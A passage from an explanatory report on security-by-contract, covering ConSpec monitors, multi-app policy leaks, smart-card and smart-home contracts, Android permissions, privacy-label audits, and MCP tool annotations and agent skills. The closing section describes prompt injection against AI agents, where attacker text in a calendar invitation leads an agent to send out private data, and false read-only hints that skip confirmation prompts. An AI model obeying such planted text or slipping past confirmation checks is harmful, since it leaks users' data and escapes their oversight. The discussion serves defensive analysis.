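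The rule for Snake is not race-free. Suppose one thread is about to open a connection while another is about to read the memory. The rule allows the connection followed by the reading, but not the reverse. With weak synchronisation, the following can happen:

1. The first thread passes its check, because the program has not read the memory yet, and releases the lock.
2. The second thread passes its own check, which records that the program is reading the memory, and reads it.
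3. The first thread opens its connection.

The program has now connected after reading the memory, which the policy forbids, so the inliner is not secure. Strong synchronisation prevents this, but it also prevents the second thread from reading the memory while the connection is opening. The policy allows that overlap, so an inliner that uses strong synchronisation is not transparent. In a game like Snake this is harmless, because the player will hardly notice a short delay.

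Sometimes the author can rewrite a policy to make it race-free. The 1000-byte limit is not race-free because its `AFTER` clause raises the count only when a send has finished. If the count is at 950 and an application makes two 50-byte sends, the policy allows the second only if it starts before the first returns. If the `BEFORE` clause instead adds the full length of the data to the count immediately, the order doesn't matter, because the policy allows any set of sends whose lengths add up to at most 1000. However, the monitor then also counts bytes that the network call fails to send, so an application with a poor connection would reach its limit early.

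## What changes when several applications share a device?

Matching and monitoring, as S3MS designed them, deal with one application at a time. A phone usually holds many, and two applications that each comply with a policy can break it together.

### Two contracts that each match

Suppose Alice's policy is the strict contact-list rule, and she installs two applications. Organizer's contract lets it open the list but rules out all connections. Radio's contract lets it connect but rules out opening the list. Both contracts match the policy, so both applications run without a monitor. Then the following happens:

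1. Organizer opens the contact list.
2. Organizer copies the names and numbers into a file that other applications can read.
3. Radio reads the file.
4. Radio opens a connection and sends the contents to its developer.

Both applications have complied with their contracts, but a stranger has Alice's contacts. If one application had performed every step, the policy would have stopped it at step 4. Monitoring both applications would not have helped, because a monitor with the `Session` scope tracks each one separately, and Radio never opened the list.

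*Security for Mobile Systems*, a student project description from the Technical University of Denmark, describes the same attack on a service that vetted Android applications at installation. Two applications that look harmless can communicate once both are on the phone. The description proposes security-by-contract as an easy remedy, but the S3MS version has the same weakness because it also checks each application alone.

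Limits on quantity fail in a similar way. Alice's original policy allowed each application five messages a day, so ten applications could send fifty. If she is worried about her phone bill, she probably wants a limit for the whole phone. Suppose she sets it at five messages in total and installs two games whose contracts each allow three. Each contract matches her policy, because three is less than five, but together the games can send six.

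### When one check at a time is enough

The device as a whole produces an interleaving of its applications' traces, which merges them into one sequence but keeps each application's events in their own order. Write L(C₁) ∥ L(C₂) for the set of all interleavings of a trace from L(C₁) with a trace from L(C₂). A device-wide policy P holds for two applications if

L(C₁) ∥ L(C₂) ⊆ L(P).

Matching establishes only that L(C₁) ⊆ L(P) and L(C₂) ⊆ L(P). These two facts guarantee the device-wide policy, whatever the contracts are, exactly when

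L(P) ∥ L(P) ⊆ L(P).

If this condition holds, any interleaving of the two applications' traces is an interleaving of two traces from L(P), and is therefore also in L(P). Otherwise, two applications whose contracts are identical to the policy will each match it, but together they can violate it.

A rule that checks each call separately meets the condition. If every application connects only to https addresses, so does the phone. The message limit doesn't meet it, because two traces of three messages each can merge into one of six. The contact-list rule doesn't either, because a trace that opens the list and a trace that opens a connection are each acceptable but can merge into a forbidden one. Matching one contract at a time is therefore reliable for simple bans, but not for many of the history-based rules that distinguished ConSpec from a permission switch.

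Aktug and Naliuka list `Global` among the scopes that matching can handle. A program can compare the contract and policy automata, but for a device-wide counter the result shows only what one application could do if the count started at zero and no other application changed it. A developer also cannot truthfully write a contract with `Global` scope, because it would make promises about other companies' software.

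### What the Global scope offers a monitor

If Alice's limit has `Global` scope and the first game sends three messages and the second sends two, the monitor refuses the next message from either game.

A message limit shared by several applications works only if every application that can send messages is monitored. On the .NET phone, an application whose contract matches the policy runs without hooks, so its messages are not counted. If one game matches and another has no contract, the first can send three messages uncounted while the second's monitor allows it the full limit of five, for a total of eight. The policy writer can avoid this by supplying the policy only in executable form, which rules out matching. The Java ME prototype would suit such policies better because its checks are inside the phone's libraries.

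A shared count also lets one application use up the others' allowance. ConSpec can't divide the allowance among the applications because an event does not include the name of the calling application.

The `Global` scope is far too strict for the contact-list rule. Once any application had opened the list, no application could connect to the network. If the policy kept the variable that records this from one run to the next, opening the address book once would block the phone's applications from the network permanently. The rule records the order of events, not where the data went, so along with Radio it would block a web browser that had never received the contact data.

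### Checking everything on the device

A sound check before running needs the contracts of all installed applications. With n applications, the condition becomes

L(C₁) ∥ … ∥ L(Cₙ) ⊆ L(P).

A direct search for a counterexample grows quickly as applications are added. An application that may send up to three messages needs four states to count them, from zero to three, so ten such applications have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of states.

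For a simple limit, the phone could reserve part of the allowance instead. When Alice installs the first game, the phone reserves three of her five messages, which leaves two. The second game's contract allows three, so it doesn't match the remaining allowance, and the phone gives that game a monitor with a limit of two. The total can never exceed five, and only one of the games needs a monitor. The drawback is that the first game may never use the messages reserved for it.

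The phone would also have to repeat the check whenever something changed:

- **Installation.** The phone adds the new contract to those it already holds. For an application without a contract, it can use the limits that the monitor enforces.
- **Update.** The phone replaces the old contract with the new one and checks again, because an update may add a call that is harmless alone but not in combination.
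- **Removal.** Removing an application cannot make the others break a policy that only forbids behaviour. However, messages it has already sent still count towards a permanent limit, so the phone can't simply return its allowance. Other applications may also depend on the one that Alice removes.

For the contact-list rule, this check would reject any pair in which one application opens the list and the other connects, probably including the address book and the browser. To separate Radio from the browser, contracts would have to state which applications exchange data, as they do in later versions of security-by-contract.

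### Permitted callers on a smart card

A phone's SIM card can run several small Java programs, called applets, from companies that do not trust each other. *Load Time Code Validation for Mobile Phone Java Cards* (Gadyatskaya, Massacci and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Purse, a payment applet, and Transport, a ticketing applet that would use Purse for payment. A firewall separates the applets, but an applet can offer methods, called services, to others. Any applet can call a service unless the provider's code checks the caller. The list of permitted callers is part of that code, so changing the list means reinstalling the provider, often after removing every applet that refers to it.

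In their scheme, each applet brings a contract with four parts:

| Part of the contract | Purse | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Services it provides | payment | none |
| Services its code calls | none | Purse's payment service |
| Who may call its services | Transport may call payment | no one |
| Services it cannot work without | none | none |

The card keeps the contracts of all installed applets, and together they form its policy. When a new applet arrives, a program on the card called the ClaimChecker first compares the applet's contract with its code. This is much easier than checking a phone application, because only one Java Card instruction, `invokeinterface`, can call another applet's service. The ClaimChecker finds every use of that instruction and rejects the applet if its contract omits any of the services called.

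A second program, the PolicyChecker, then compares the contract with those already on the card:

- **Loading.** The providers must permit every service call in the new applet's code, and the new applet must permit every installed applet that calls its services. Any service that it cannot work without must be present.
- **Removal.** The card refuses to remove an applet if another one cannot work without its services.
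- **Change of permissions.** A provider can add a permitted caller at any time, without reinstalling anything. It cannot withdraw permission from an installed applet whose code still calls the service.

Suppose a messaging applet tries to use Purse's payment service. If its contract declares the call, the PolicyChecker rejects the applet because Purse has not permitted the call. If the contract hides the call, the ClaimChecker finds it in the code. In either case the applet doesn't load, because smart cards have too little computing power to run a monitor that could block the call at runtime.

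The researchers prove that applets on the card call a service only when its provider has authorised the call, assuming that the card's Java system works correctly and that nobody can forge an applet's identity. The guarantee about needed services is weaker, because the card trusts a provider to supply a working service when another applet asks for it (Gadyatskaya, Lostal and Massacci, 2011, *Load Time Security Verification. The Claim Checker*).

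The rule about withdrawing permission is awkward because the researchers count former business partners among the possible attackers. If Purse's owner falls out with Transport's, Purse cannot withdraw Transport's permission until someone removes Transport from the card.

The scheme also checks only direct calls, so it doesn't protect a provider from a permitted caller that shares the provider's data. Transport could pass on what it learns from Purse through a service of its own, and every check would succeed. In Alice's case, an address book that permitted Organizer to call it could not stop Organizer from passing its data to Radio. *Can We Support Applications' Evolution in Multi-Application Smart Cards by Security-by-Contract?* had proposed the broader aim of preventing illegal exchanges of information between applications.

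The card manufacturer allowed 10 KB of permanent memory and 1 KB of working memory. The prototype needed 8 KB for its programs and 390 bytes for the policy. It used less than 100 bytes of working memory beyond a 256-byte buffer that the card already had. It supported ten applets with up to eight services each, while the cards in use at the time held four to seven packages, with at most one service each. Gadyatskaya and colleagues call the extra loading time insignificant, but they give no measurements.

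They also explain that an application store could not do this work, because it doesn't know which applications a device already holds and cannot test every combination. A store with 1000 applications would have almost 500,000 pairs to consider, not counting larger groups.

### Bundles on a home gateway

The problem also arises outside smart cards. Philippov, Gadyatskaya and Massacci (2012) note in *Security of the OSGi platform* that browsers, phones, vehicles and smart homes run components that can share services even though the platform isolates them. OSGi is a Java platform whose components, called bundles, can be added or removed while the system runs.

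*Security-by-Contract for the OSGi Platform* (Gadyatskaya, Massacci and Philippov, 2012) puts the contract in the bundle's manifest, the file that describes it to the platform. The contract states what the bundle needs and which other bundles may use it. At installation, the platform matches the contract against a policy that combines the contracts of the bundles already installed. The case study is a home gateway, which runs services from several suppliers. Without such contracts, each supplier has to mix access checks into its bundle's ordinary code, which the researchers call a well-known source of errors.

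### Following the data through a smart home

For smart homes, Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci (2021), in *S×C4IoT*, have a fog node do the matching. This is a trusted computer on the local network that takes over work from weaker devices. A device's contract is a set of rules, each with five fields. The following two rules, written for illustration, describe a camera and a digital photo frame:

| Field | Camera | Photo frame |
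|---|---|---|
| Device | camera | frame |
| Domain (where the rule applies) | home network | home network |
| Provides | snapshot | album |
| Shares (who may use the service) | frame, phone | phone, television |
| Invokes (services it may use) | none | camera's snapshot |

The frame may use the camera, and the phone and the television may use the frame. But the television could then receive pictures from the camera, which has not shared them with it. The fog node calls this an illegal information exchange and refuses the frame. More generally, if a rule R₂ invokes a service that a rule R₁ provides, the fog node requires

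Shares(R₂) ⊆ Shares(R₁).

The condition also covers longer chains. If a rule R₃ invokes a service from R₂, then Shares(R₃) ⊆ Shares(R₂) ⊆ Shares(R₁), so a device outside the camera's list cannot receive pictures through intermediaries. The smart-card scheme lacks this protection. If Alice's contact list were shared only with Organizer, Organizer could not offer Radio any service under the rule that lets Organizer read the list.

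But the check works on one rule at a time, and Giaretta and colleagues describe a leak that it misses. A smart button has one rule that lets it take snapshots with a camera but share nothing, and another that lets an online storage service fetch its status reports. Both rules pass the check. Malware in the button can then hide a snapshot in a status report while all the traffic stays within the contracts. Protection depends on the button's software keeping its two functions apart. The design includes a proof that a device's software follows its contract, but the prototype replaces this proof with a yes-or-no flag.

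The fog node's policy consists of the contracts of all connected devices and any rules that the administrator adds. A new contract matches if the combined set still contains no illegal exchange and no rule that restricts another rule for the same device. Because of the second condition, the fog node can refuse a contract that allows less than the policy, even though such a contract would always match on an S3MS phone. In one example, the policy already lets a lamp offer three services to certain devices, and the fog node refuses the lamp because its new contract offers only two of them to the same devices.

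The fog node repeats its check when a device's software or contract changes, leaving the old contract out of the comparison. It accepts an update that withdraws a service other devices need, because two devices that depend on each other could otherwise block each other's updates forever. Accepting such an update can cause problems, as in the researchers' example of a manufacturer that restricts a door lock to the home network while the owner is out. When he returns, he cannot open the door with his phone, which is still connected through the internet. If a device that others depend on tries to leave, the fog node warns the administrator and tries to keep it connected.

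Neither the smart-card contracts nor the smart-home contracts can limit how many times an action occurs, so a limit such as five messages for the whole phone still needs a shared monitor or an allowance reserved for each application.

The smart-home contracts were small enough for most devices. A contract with one rule took 379 bytes, one with eight rules took 3,069, and one with 64 rules took 24,622. Eight rules would fill about 9% of the permanent memory of an Arduino Uno, a cheap board often used with sensors, but that figure doesn't include the missing proof.

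In timing tests, two simulated devices exchanged messages, and the receiver matched the sender's contract against the policy each time. With 64 rules in each contract and 128 in the policy, a message took about 28.9 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 milliseconds without contracts. Matching accounted for about 7 milliseconds of the difference. The researchers attributed most of the rest to the program that relayed the messages, which became erratic when messages exceeded 8 KB. A real network would need to match a contract only when a device joined or changed, so even the full delay would hardly matter.

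## Why did phones adopt permission lists instead of contracts?

Android, Google's operating system for phones, came out in September 2008, seven months after S3MS had planned to finish its prototype. Android applications also carry a declaration, a manifest file in the installation package where the developer lists the permissions the application needs. The phone refuses any protected action whose permission is not on the list. In early versions, the user saw the list and decided whether to install the application.

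Android therefore had two parts of security-by-contract, a machine-readable claim that travelled with the code and a decision made before the code ran. But the claim could not describe behaviour over time, and no program compared it with the owner's policy.

### The chess game on Android

The S3MS chess game sends its moves by text message or over the network, so an Android version would need these two lines in its manifest:

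```
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.SEND_SMS" />
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET" />
```

The first line does not say how many messages the game may send, or to which numbers. A contract can be more specific:

| | Android permission list | ConSpec contract |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | cannot be declared | at most 100 messages and 2000 bytes per run |
| Arguments | any phone number and any address | for example, only numbers that begin with a national prefix |
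| Order | no restrictions | for example, no connections after the game has opened the contact list |
| Reader | the user and the app store | a matching program on the phone |
| User's part | yes or no | a policy chosen in advance |
| Enforcement | Android's system services and the Linux kernel | a monitor, unless a signature or proof shows that the code complies |

In ConSpec terms, a permission list is a text with no variables, in which every method that needs an undeclared permission has a guard that is always false. Its automaton has a single state. Matching would therefore be trivial. If D is the set of permissions an application declares and U is the set its user accepts, the application complies exactly when

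D ⊆ U.

A phone could check this instantly, but Android had no U because it never asked users for general preferences. It showed them D each time and left the comparison to them. Researchers built a tool called Kirin to automate this step. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) explains that Kirin read an application's permission requests during installation and checked them against a set of security rules.

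Android does better than S3MS on enforcement. A developer gains nothing by leaving a permission off the list, because the protected calls then fail. No certifier or proof has to show that the code stays within the permissions it lists.

Felt and colleagues found that when an application calls a protected method, a library inside the application passes the request to a separate system process, which checks the permission before acting. If the application skips the library and contacts the system process directly, that process still checks the permission. For network connections, Bluetooth and external storage, Android assigns the application to a Linux group and the kernel enforces the permission. These checks also apply to native code, which could bypass the inlined checks of S3MS.NET.

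Android has no single checkpoint. Its developers placed permission checks throughout the system services, and any application can call a method that lacks one. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports that any application could view or edit the photo library without a permission. ConSpec also leaves a method unchecked if no clause covers it.

A list of separate permissions also doesn't show the risk of combining them. *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) reports the criticism that some combinations are far more dangerous than the individual permissions, and that the system had no way to tell users this. An application that can read contacts and use the internet can send the contacts anywhere. The strict contact-list rule would prevent this.

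### The move to run-time permissions

Early Android made users accept an application's whole list of permissions or cancel the installation. Android 6.0, released in 2015, let them decide on sensitive permissions while the application was running. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, explained that the new model applied to applications written for Android 6.0 and running on it. Smith and Hogben (2016), in *Marshmallow and User Data*, reminded developers that the model was mandatory for all such applications.

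According to Android Developers, Google's documentation site, the change gave users better visibility and control, since they could grant or revoke each permission separately. It also simplified installation and automatic updates. Under the old system, Android did not automatically update an application whose new version requested more permissions. Felt and colleagues had pointed out in 2011 that this gave developers a reason to request permissions they did not need yet.

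Android still requires developers to declare in the manifest every permission an application might request. It grants the less sensitive ones automatically at installation, and the application has to ask for the others while it runs. The list is therefore an upper bound on requests, much as a contract is an upper bound on behaviour.

Asking later gives the user some context. If Bob starts a chess match by text message and the game then asks to send messages, he can see why. But he can't approve a set number of messages, and S3MS had tried to get rid of this kind of prompt.

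### How accurate the lists were

To find out whether developers requested the right permissions, Felt and colleagues first had to work out which methods needed which permissions. Google's documentation listed permissions for only 78 methods. The researchers modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, then called its methods with automatically generated tests, many of which they adjusted by hand. They covered 85% of the programming interface and found 1,259 methods that needed a permission.

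Their tool, Stowaway, finds the calls in a compiled application, looks up the permissions they need and compares these with the manifest. The researchers collected 964 applications in October 2010, mostly the most popular free ones, and set aside 24 for testing the tool. They checked the results for 40 of the rest by hand. Stowaway had reported unnecessary permissions in 18 of these and was right about 17.

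Stowaway then reported unnecessary permissions in 323 of the other 900, or about 36%. Among the 795 applications that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had just one, and 94% had four or fewer.

Many of the errors came from developers' confusion. Of the applications that requested camera access without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera application to take the picture, and only that application needed the permission. Other applications requested permissions with similar names or kept one that they had used for testing. One requested a permission that a highly ranked web page wrongly described as necessary.

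Au and colleagues put more weight on incentives. A missing permission breaks the application, while an extra one does the developer no obvious harm, so requesting too much is safer. They also considered whether developers were struggling to keep up with changes, since each Android release altered about four permissions on average. They found that the permissions developers requested unnecessarily were almost never ones Google had removed or retired.

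Contracts would probably have had the same problem. A developer unsure how many messages a game might send could write a large number. In S3MS this would have been a disadvantage, because a looser contract matches fewer policies.

### How many users read them

Felt, Ha and colleagues tested the other half of Android's design, the user's decision. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside applications. In October they watched and interviewed 25 users in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an application. Of the laboratory group, 42% did not know that permissions existed.

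Each survey respondent saw three of eleven permission warnings and had to identify what each one allowed. Only 3% got all three right. The test was strict, and the question about the camera permission was almost unfair. The correct answer included access to stored photos, because the photo library had no protection, and few people would have guessed that. The laboratory participants did better, and 24% of them showed a competent understanding.

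One in five laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permission warnings had led them to cancel an installation. The researchers suggested that these users might protect others by writing reviews.

These results support one part of the S3MS design, because a matching program would read every declaration. But users who do not understand what a permission allows would struggle to write a policy, or even to choose one from a menu with descriptions as unclear as Android's warnings.

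### Privacy labels

Apple and Google later required a second kind of declaration, the privacy label, which lists the types of personal data an application collects and shares. Developers supply this information themselves, and it appears on the application's store page. Apple introduced its labels in 2020, and Google's version, the Data Safety section, became mandatory in July 2022.

Four recent audits tested these labels. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris et al., 2024) ran Android applications automatically, recorded their calls to sensitive functions and intercepted their network traffic. *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri et al., 2026) did something similar with Apple Vision Pro applications, which need the same kinds of declaration as iPhone applications. It explored each application for 20 minutes using a purpose-built device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and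 keyboard.

The other two audits, *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026), used language models to extract claims from developers' privacy policies and compared those claims with the labels.

| Audit | Sample | Comparison | Share of applications with at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkalakis and colleagues | almost 5,000 Android applications | label and behaviour | 81% |
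| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro applications | label, privacy policy and manifest against network traffic | 58% |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | label and privacy policy | nearly 53% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android applications | label and privacy policy | over 90% |

The percentages are not equally reliable. Arkalakis and colleagues count any undeclared access to personal data as a discrepancy, but Google does not require apps to declare data that stays on the phone, some transfers to service providers, or transfers the user has agreed to. Some of the 81% may therefore have followed Google's rules. The researchers consider these exemptions loopholes.

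The figure from Khatun and Bello is even harder to interpret. They made 28 comparisons for each application, checking the collection and sharing of 14 types of data. If their method made independent errors in 5% of comparisons, about three-quarters of applications would show at least one mismatch even if every label and policy agreed. Their finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed is more informative. Neither this audit nor the main comparison by Silva and colleagues shows whether the label or the policy is wrong. Silva and colleagues also analysed the games' code and found that the labels covered only 36.4% of the potential accesses to sensitive data.

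The Vision Pro audit gives the clearest evidence of false declarations. Since 2024 Apple has required some applications to include a privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that Apple uses in automated review. Of the 324 applications audited, 84 had a manifest, and 41 of those manifests did not match the application's behaviour. In 23 of them, the developer declared no tracking, but the application sent data to known tracking companies. Apple reproduced the findings after Xiong and colleagues reported them.

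Most of the undisclosed traffic came from third-party code that developers had built into their applications, often for analytics. When the researchers wrote to developers, some replied that they had relied on the third party's documentation.

Developers tended to request too many permissions but declare too little on labels, probably because Android blocks a call without the right permission, while a false label does not stop the application from working. A ConSpec contract backed by a proof would have discouraged both errors, because the proof would fail if the contract left something out, and a contract that allowed too much would match fewer policies.

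For the 23 falsely declared applications, a contract listing the permitted addresses would have been enough. MobileJam, the traffic application in the KTH tests, already had a contract that allowed connections to a single address. But the developers of the 23 applications would have needed to know which addresses their third-party code used, and many apparently did not.

### What could explain the choice

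Google's stated reasons for run-time permissions are about when users give approval, so they don't explain why Android never had contracts. The possible explanations rely on indirect evidence.

Google controlled its operating system, whereas S3MS did not control the phones it worked with. The .NET team therefore had to put checks into each application, while Google could put them in the system, which made proofs and inlining unnecessary for simple permissions. This difference in control is well documented, but the claim that it explains Android's lack of contracts is an inference. It also does not explain why developers could not declare numerical limits. Android already counted the text messages each application sent in a set period and asked the user to confirm once the count passed a fixed limit, so Google could have let developers declare a lower limit of their own.

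Another explanation is the work of writing contracts. Massacci said in 2008 that developers would carry on as before, except that they would "present an electronic contract and develop a verification process to the mobile operator", which would be a lot of extra work for a small company. Evidence from permission lists suggests that developers have trouble even with simple declarations, but S3MS published no test of how outside developers coped with ConSpec. Tools could have reduced the work. Windows Phone 7 came with one that scanned an application's code and suggested the permissions it needed, but it would be harder to calculate a limit on messages or bytes this way.

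The platforms also shared no vocabulary. ConSpec rules refer to methods by name, so the chess game would need different contracts for .NET and Java ME. Android 2.2 had 8,648 public methods, and Google reduced the protected ones to 134 named permissions that developers could look up and users could, in principle, read. People can still disagree about what a fixed term covers. One Vision Pro developer argued that "Usage Data" covered a device identifier, although Apple's definitions list identifiers separately. These examples show that a common vocabulary takes work, but not that the lack of one discouraged anyone from using contracts.

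The lack of people to write policies probably mattered more. Desmet and colleagues had expected mobile operators and large companies to write them, but the Android Market and Apple's App Store became the main sources of applications, which left operators with less reason to set the rules. The BlackBerry came closest to a user policy. According to Au and colleagues, it gave every application a default set of permissions that the user could tighten or loosen, and it prompted the user when an application needed more. Some applications stopped working properly if the user refused even one permission. The survey by Felt, Ha and colleagues also suggests that few users would have written good policies. But Google could have supplied default policies, as Kirin's designers did with their rules, so the lack of willing users cannot be the whole explanation.

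The web had already tried something similar with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard format in which websites described their privacy practices so that software could make decisions for the user. Asim and colleagues rejected P3P for use in Aniketos, calling it complex and confusing and citing a report that criticised its privacy protection.

App-store review could plausibly have substituted for contracts on the iPhone, but not on early Android. Apple relied mainly on manual inspection, and in 2011 the iPhone asked users for permission only when an application wanted their location. Google did not review Android applications at the time, according to Felt, Ha and colleagues, and relied on permissions to warn users.

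### What became of the projects

In early 2008 Massacci said that the S3MS project was trademarking "security-by-contract" and would then look for investors. France Telecom, one of the partners, was finalising a report on commercial use, and Telecom Italia had expressed interest.

Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) and VU Amsterdam, an S3MS partner, ran a parallel project from January 2007 to January 2011. In TU/e's project description, *S-Mobile*, each application carries a "licence" detailing the capabilities it needs. The phone would enforce the licence when it received and loaded the application, and while the application ran. The project also planned to cover cars and RFID systems, and to add ways of managing trust and negotiating credentials. The description does not mention ConSpec or report any results.

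Aniketos made more definite use of ConSpec. The project drew its requirements from more than fifty scenarios in air traffic management, telecommunications and e-government. It built a graphical editor that let people write policies without knowing the language, and a module that monitored whether services followed them. Its policy authors were service designers, such as someone combining separate hotel, flight and payment services into a travel-booking service. Unlike Alice, they had a professional reason to write rules.

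Combining services also required changes to how ConSpec worked. Asim and colleagues describe two options. In the first, one policy covers all the services, and a central automaton reads events from each. In the second, each service has its own policy, and a central automaton reads state changes in those policies as events. One of their policies requires two services to come from different companies, so that neither company controls both.

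No commercial product that used ConSpec or security-by-contract appears in these accounts. This is weak evidence that none existed, since the S3MS interview dates from the project's final months and the S-Mobile description covers only its aims. Aniketos used its editor and monitor on its own research platform, and researchers went on to apply the contract idea to smart cards, OSGi and smart homes.

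## What do agent tools and plugins declare about themselves today?

Android refused any protected action that an application had not declared. The tools that AI agents use also come with declarations, but in 2026 most of these do not restrict what the tools can do.

An AI agent consists of a language model that chooses actions and a program that carries them out. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. A server offers the tools, and a host, such as a chat application or coding assistant, runs the model and forwards its calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on this subject, uses a weather tool as its example. If Alice asks her assistant about the weather in New York, the following happens:

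1. The host asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The host shows the model each tool's name, description and expected arguments.
3. The model chooses `get_weather` and fills in "New York" as the location.
4. The host sends the call to the server, which runs the tool's code.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which answers Alice.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model never sees the code and has to rely on what the server's developer wrote about the tool.

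A declaration could therefore cover the model's calls to the tool, or the actions the tool's code takes when it runs. An S3MS contract covers the code's actions. MCP has a precise notation for the calls but only a few yes-or-no fields for the actions.

### Schemas and hints in MCP

The current specification dates from July 2026, and the next Model Context Protocol revision is due on 30 March 2027. The following tool definition, written for illustration, is for a tool that sends text messages:

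```
{
  "name": "send_sms",
  "description": "Send a text message",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^\\+44" },
      "text": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 160 }
    },
    "required": ["number", "text"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
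  }
}
```

The input schema describes the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. Here the phone number must begin with +44, the British prefix, and the text can be at most 160 characters long. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, so the server should reject a call with a French number.

This looks like the S3MS rule against international calls, but it applies to the model, not the tool. The code behind `send_sms` could still send a message to France or copy Alice's text to another server without contradicting its schema.

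A schema also covers only one call at a time. It can limit the length of a message or the size of a payment, but it can't limit an agent to five messages a day. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget, and the agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight.

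The annotations describe what the tool does, using four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may be destructive, and not only additions | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties, not a closed domain | true |

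According to a March blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026), the default values deliberately assume the worst. The post recommends setting `destructiveHint` to false for tools that only add things. A text message adds something and deletes nothing, so `send_sms` would correctly set the hint to false. A host that asks for confirmation only when the hint is true would then let the agent text strangers at Alice's expense without asking her.

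In ConSpec terms, the hints are even simpler than a permission list. They have no variables or guards, so they cannot refer to a call's arguments or to anything that happened before the call.

### Who has to believe the hints

Under the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. According to the blog post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

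MCP's maintainers also distinguished hints from contracts, which in their usage are enforced by a system. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they write, it belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. MCP's annotations are therefore hints, not failed contracts. The maintainers considered the problem that S3MS tried to solve with signatures and proofs, and left it to other parts of the system.

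In practice, they say, most clients treat any installed server as trustworthy. A user who installs an unknown developer's server may therefore give its hints the same weight as those from her own company's server. A developer who falsely marks a tool as read-only can then avoid confirmation prompts in any host that skips them for read-only tools.

Even a true hint has no effect unless the host acts on it. The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, and the current page on tools says that a human should always be able to deny a call. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) explains that an annotation protects a user only if the host shows a prompt because of it. The server can also ask the user to confirm, but only through the host, and some hosts do not support this. The server then has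 to decide alone whether to proceed or refuse, and the specification does not say which it should do.

Hints also describe each tool in isolation. The maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is harmless or dangerous depending on the agent's other tools. They refer to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker may trick it into sending out private data by placing text where it will read it, for example in a calendar invitation. This is the same problem as with Organizer and Radio, except that the model, rather than a shared file, carries the data between the tools. `openWorldHint` covers part of the trifecta, but no current hint marks a tool as handling private data. Several open proposals would add one.

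### How many tools have annotations

Three studies counted annotations, and their results depend heavily on the sample. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) looked at 195 servers drawn at random from a public list of MCP servers. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some of its tools. Developers, or the software kits they use, apparently make this choice once for a whole server. The study also found that a hand-picked sample would have made annotations look 17.3 percentage points more common.

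*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a lower rate of annotation. Of the 1,856 tools it examined, 325 (about 18%) had annotations, although all had a name, a description and an input schema. Only 7% of the descriptions contained any security guidance.

Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry and found them in wide use. They did not call the tools, so they could not tell how many hints are true. Their main complaint is that even true hints would tell an agent too little. They list eight ways in which a series of successful calls can go wrong, such as paying an invoice twice because the first confirmation was lost. To avoid this, an agent needs either a way to check whether the first payment went through or a promise that the tool will ignore a duplicate. `idempotentHint`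 can express the promise, though only as a hint, but not the way to check. The annotations cannot fully express any of the capabilities that would prevent the eight problems.

### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder with written instructions in a file called SKILL.md, often accompanied by scripts. An agent that loads the skill follows the instructions and can run the scripts, using whatever access it already has. Agent Skills, the official description of the format, gives authors an optional and experimental field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". Its example is:

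```
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

This covers reading files and running shell commands that begin with `git` or `jq`. The field can therefore set conditions on arguments, which MCP's annotations can't.

However, the field does almost the opposite of a contract. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), at least one major agent stops asking for confirmation when a skill uses the listed tools, but still lets it use all the others. In such an agent, the field can only increase what a skill does without asking.

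Hosts also differ in whether they apply the field. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it. The same skill can therefore run under different rules in the two products. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a study of how skills can interact dangerously, assumes that only the host's own settings, not the field, set a boundary.

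Even when authors use the field, it may not narrow down much what a skill could do. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, of which 100 list tools and 94 of those include a shell. An unrestricted shell can start almost any program, so a user who sees one listed learns little about what the skill will do.

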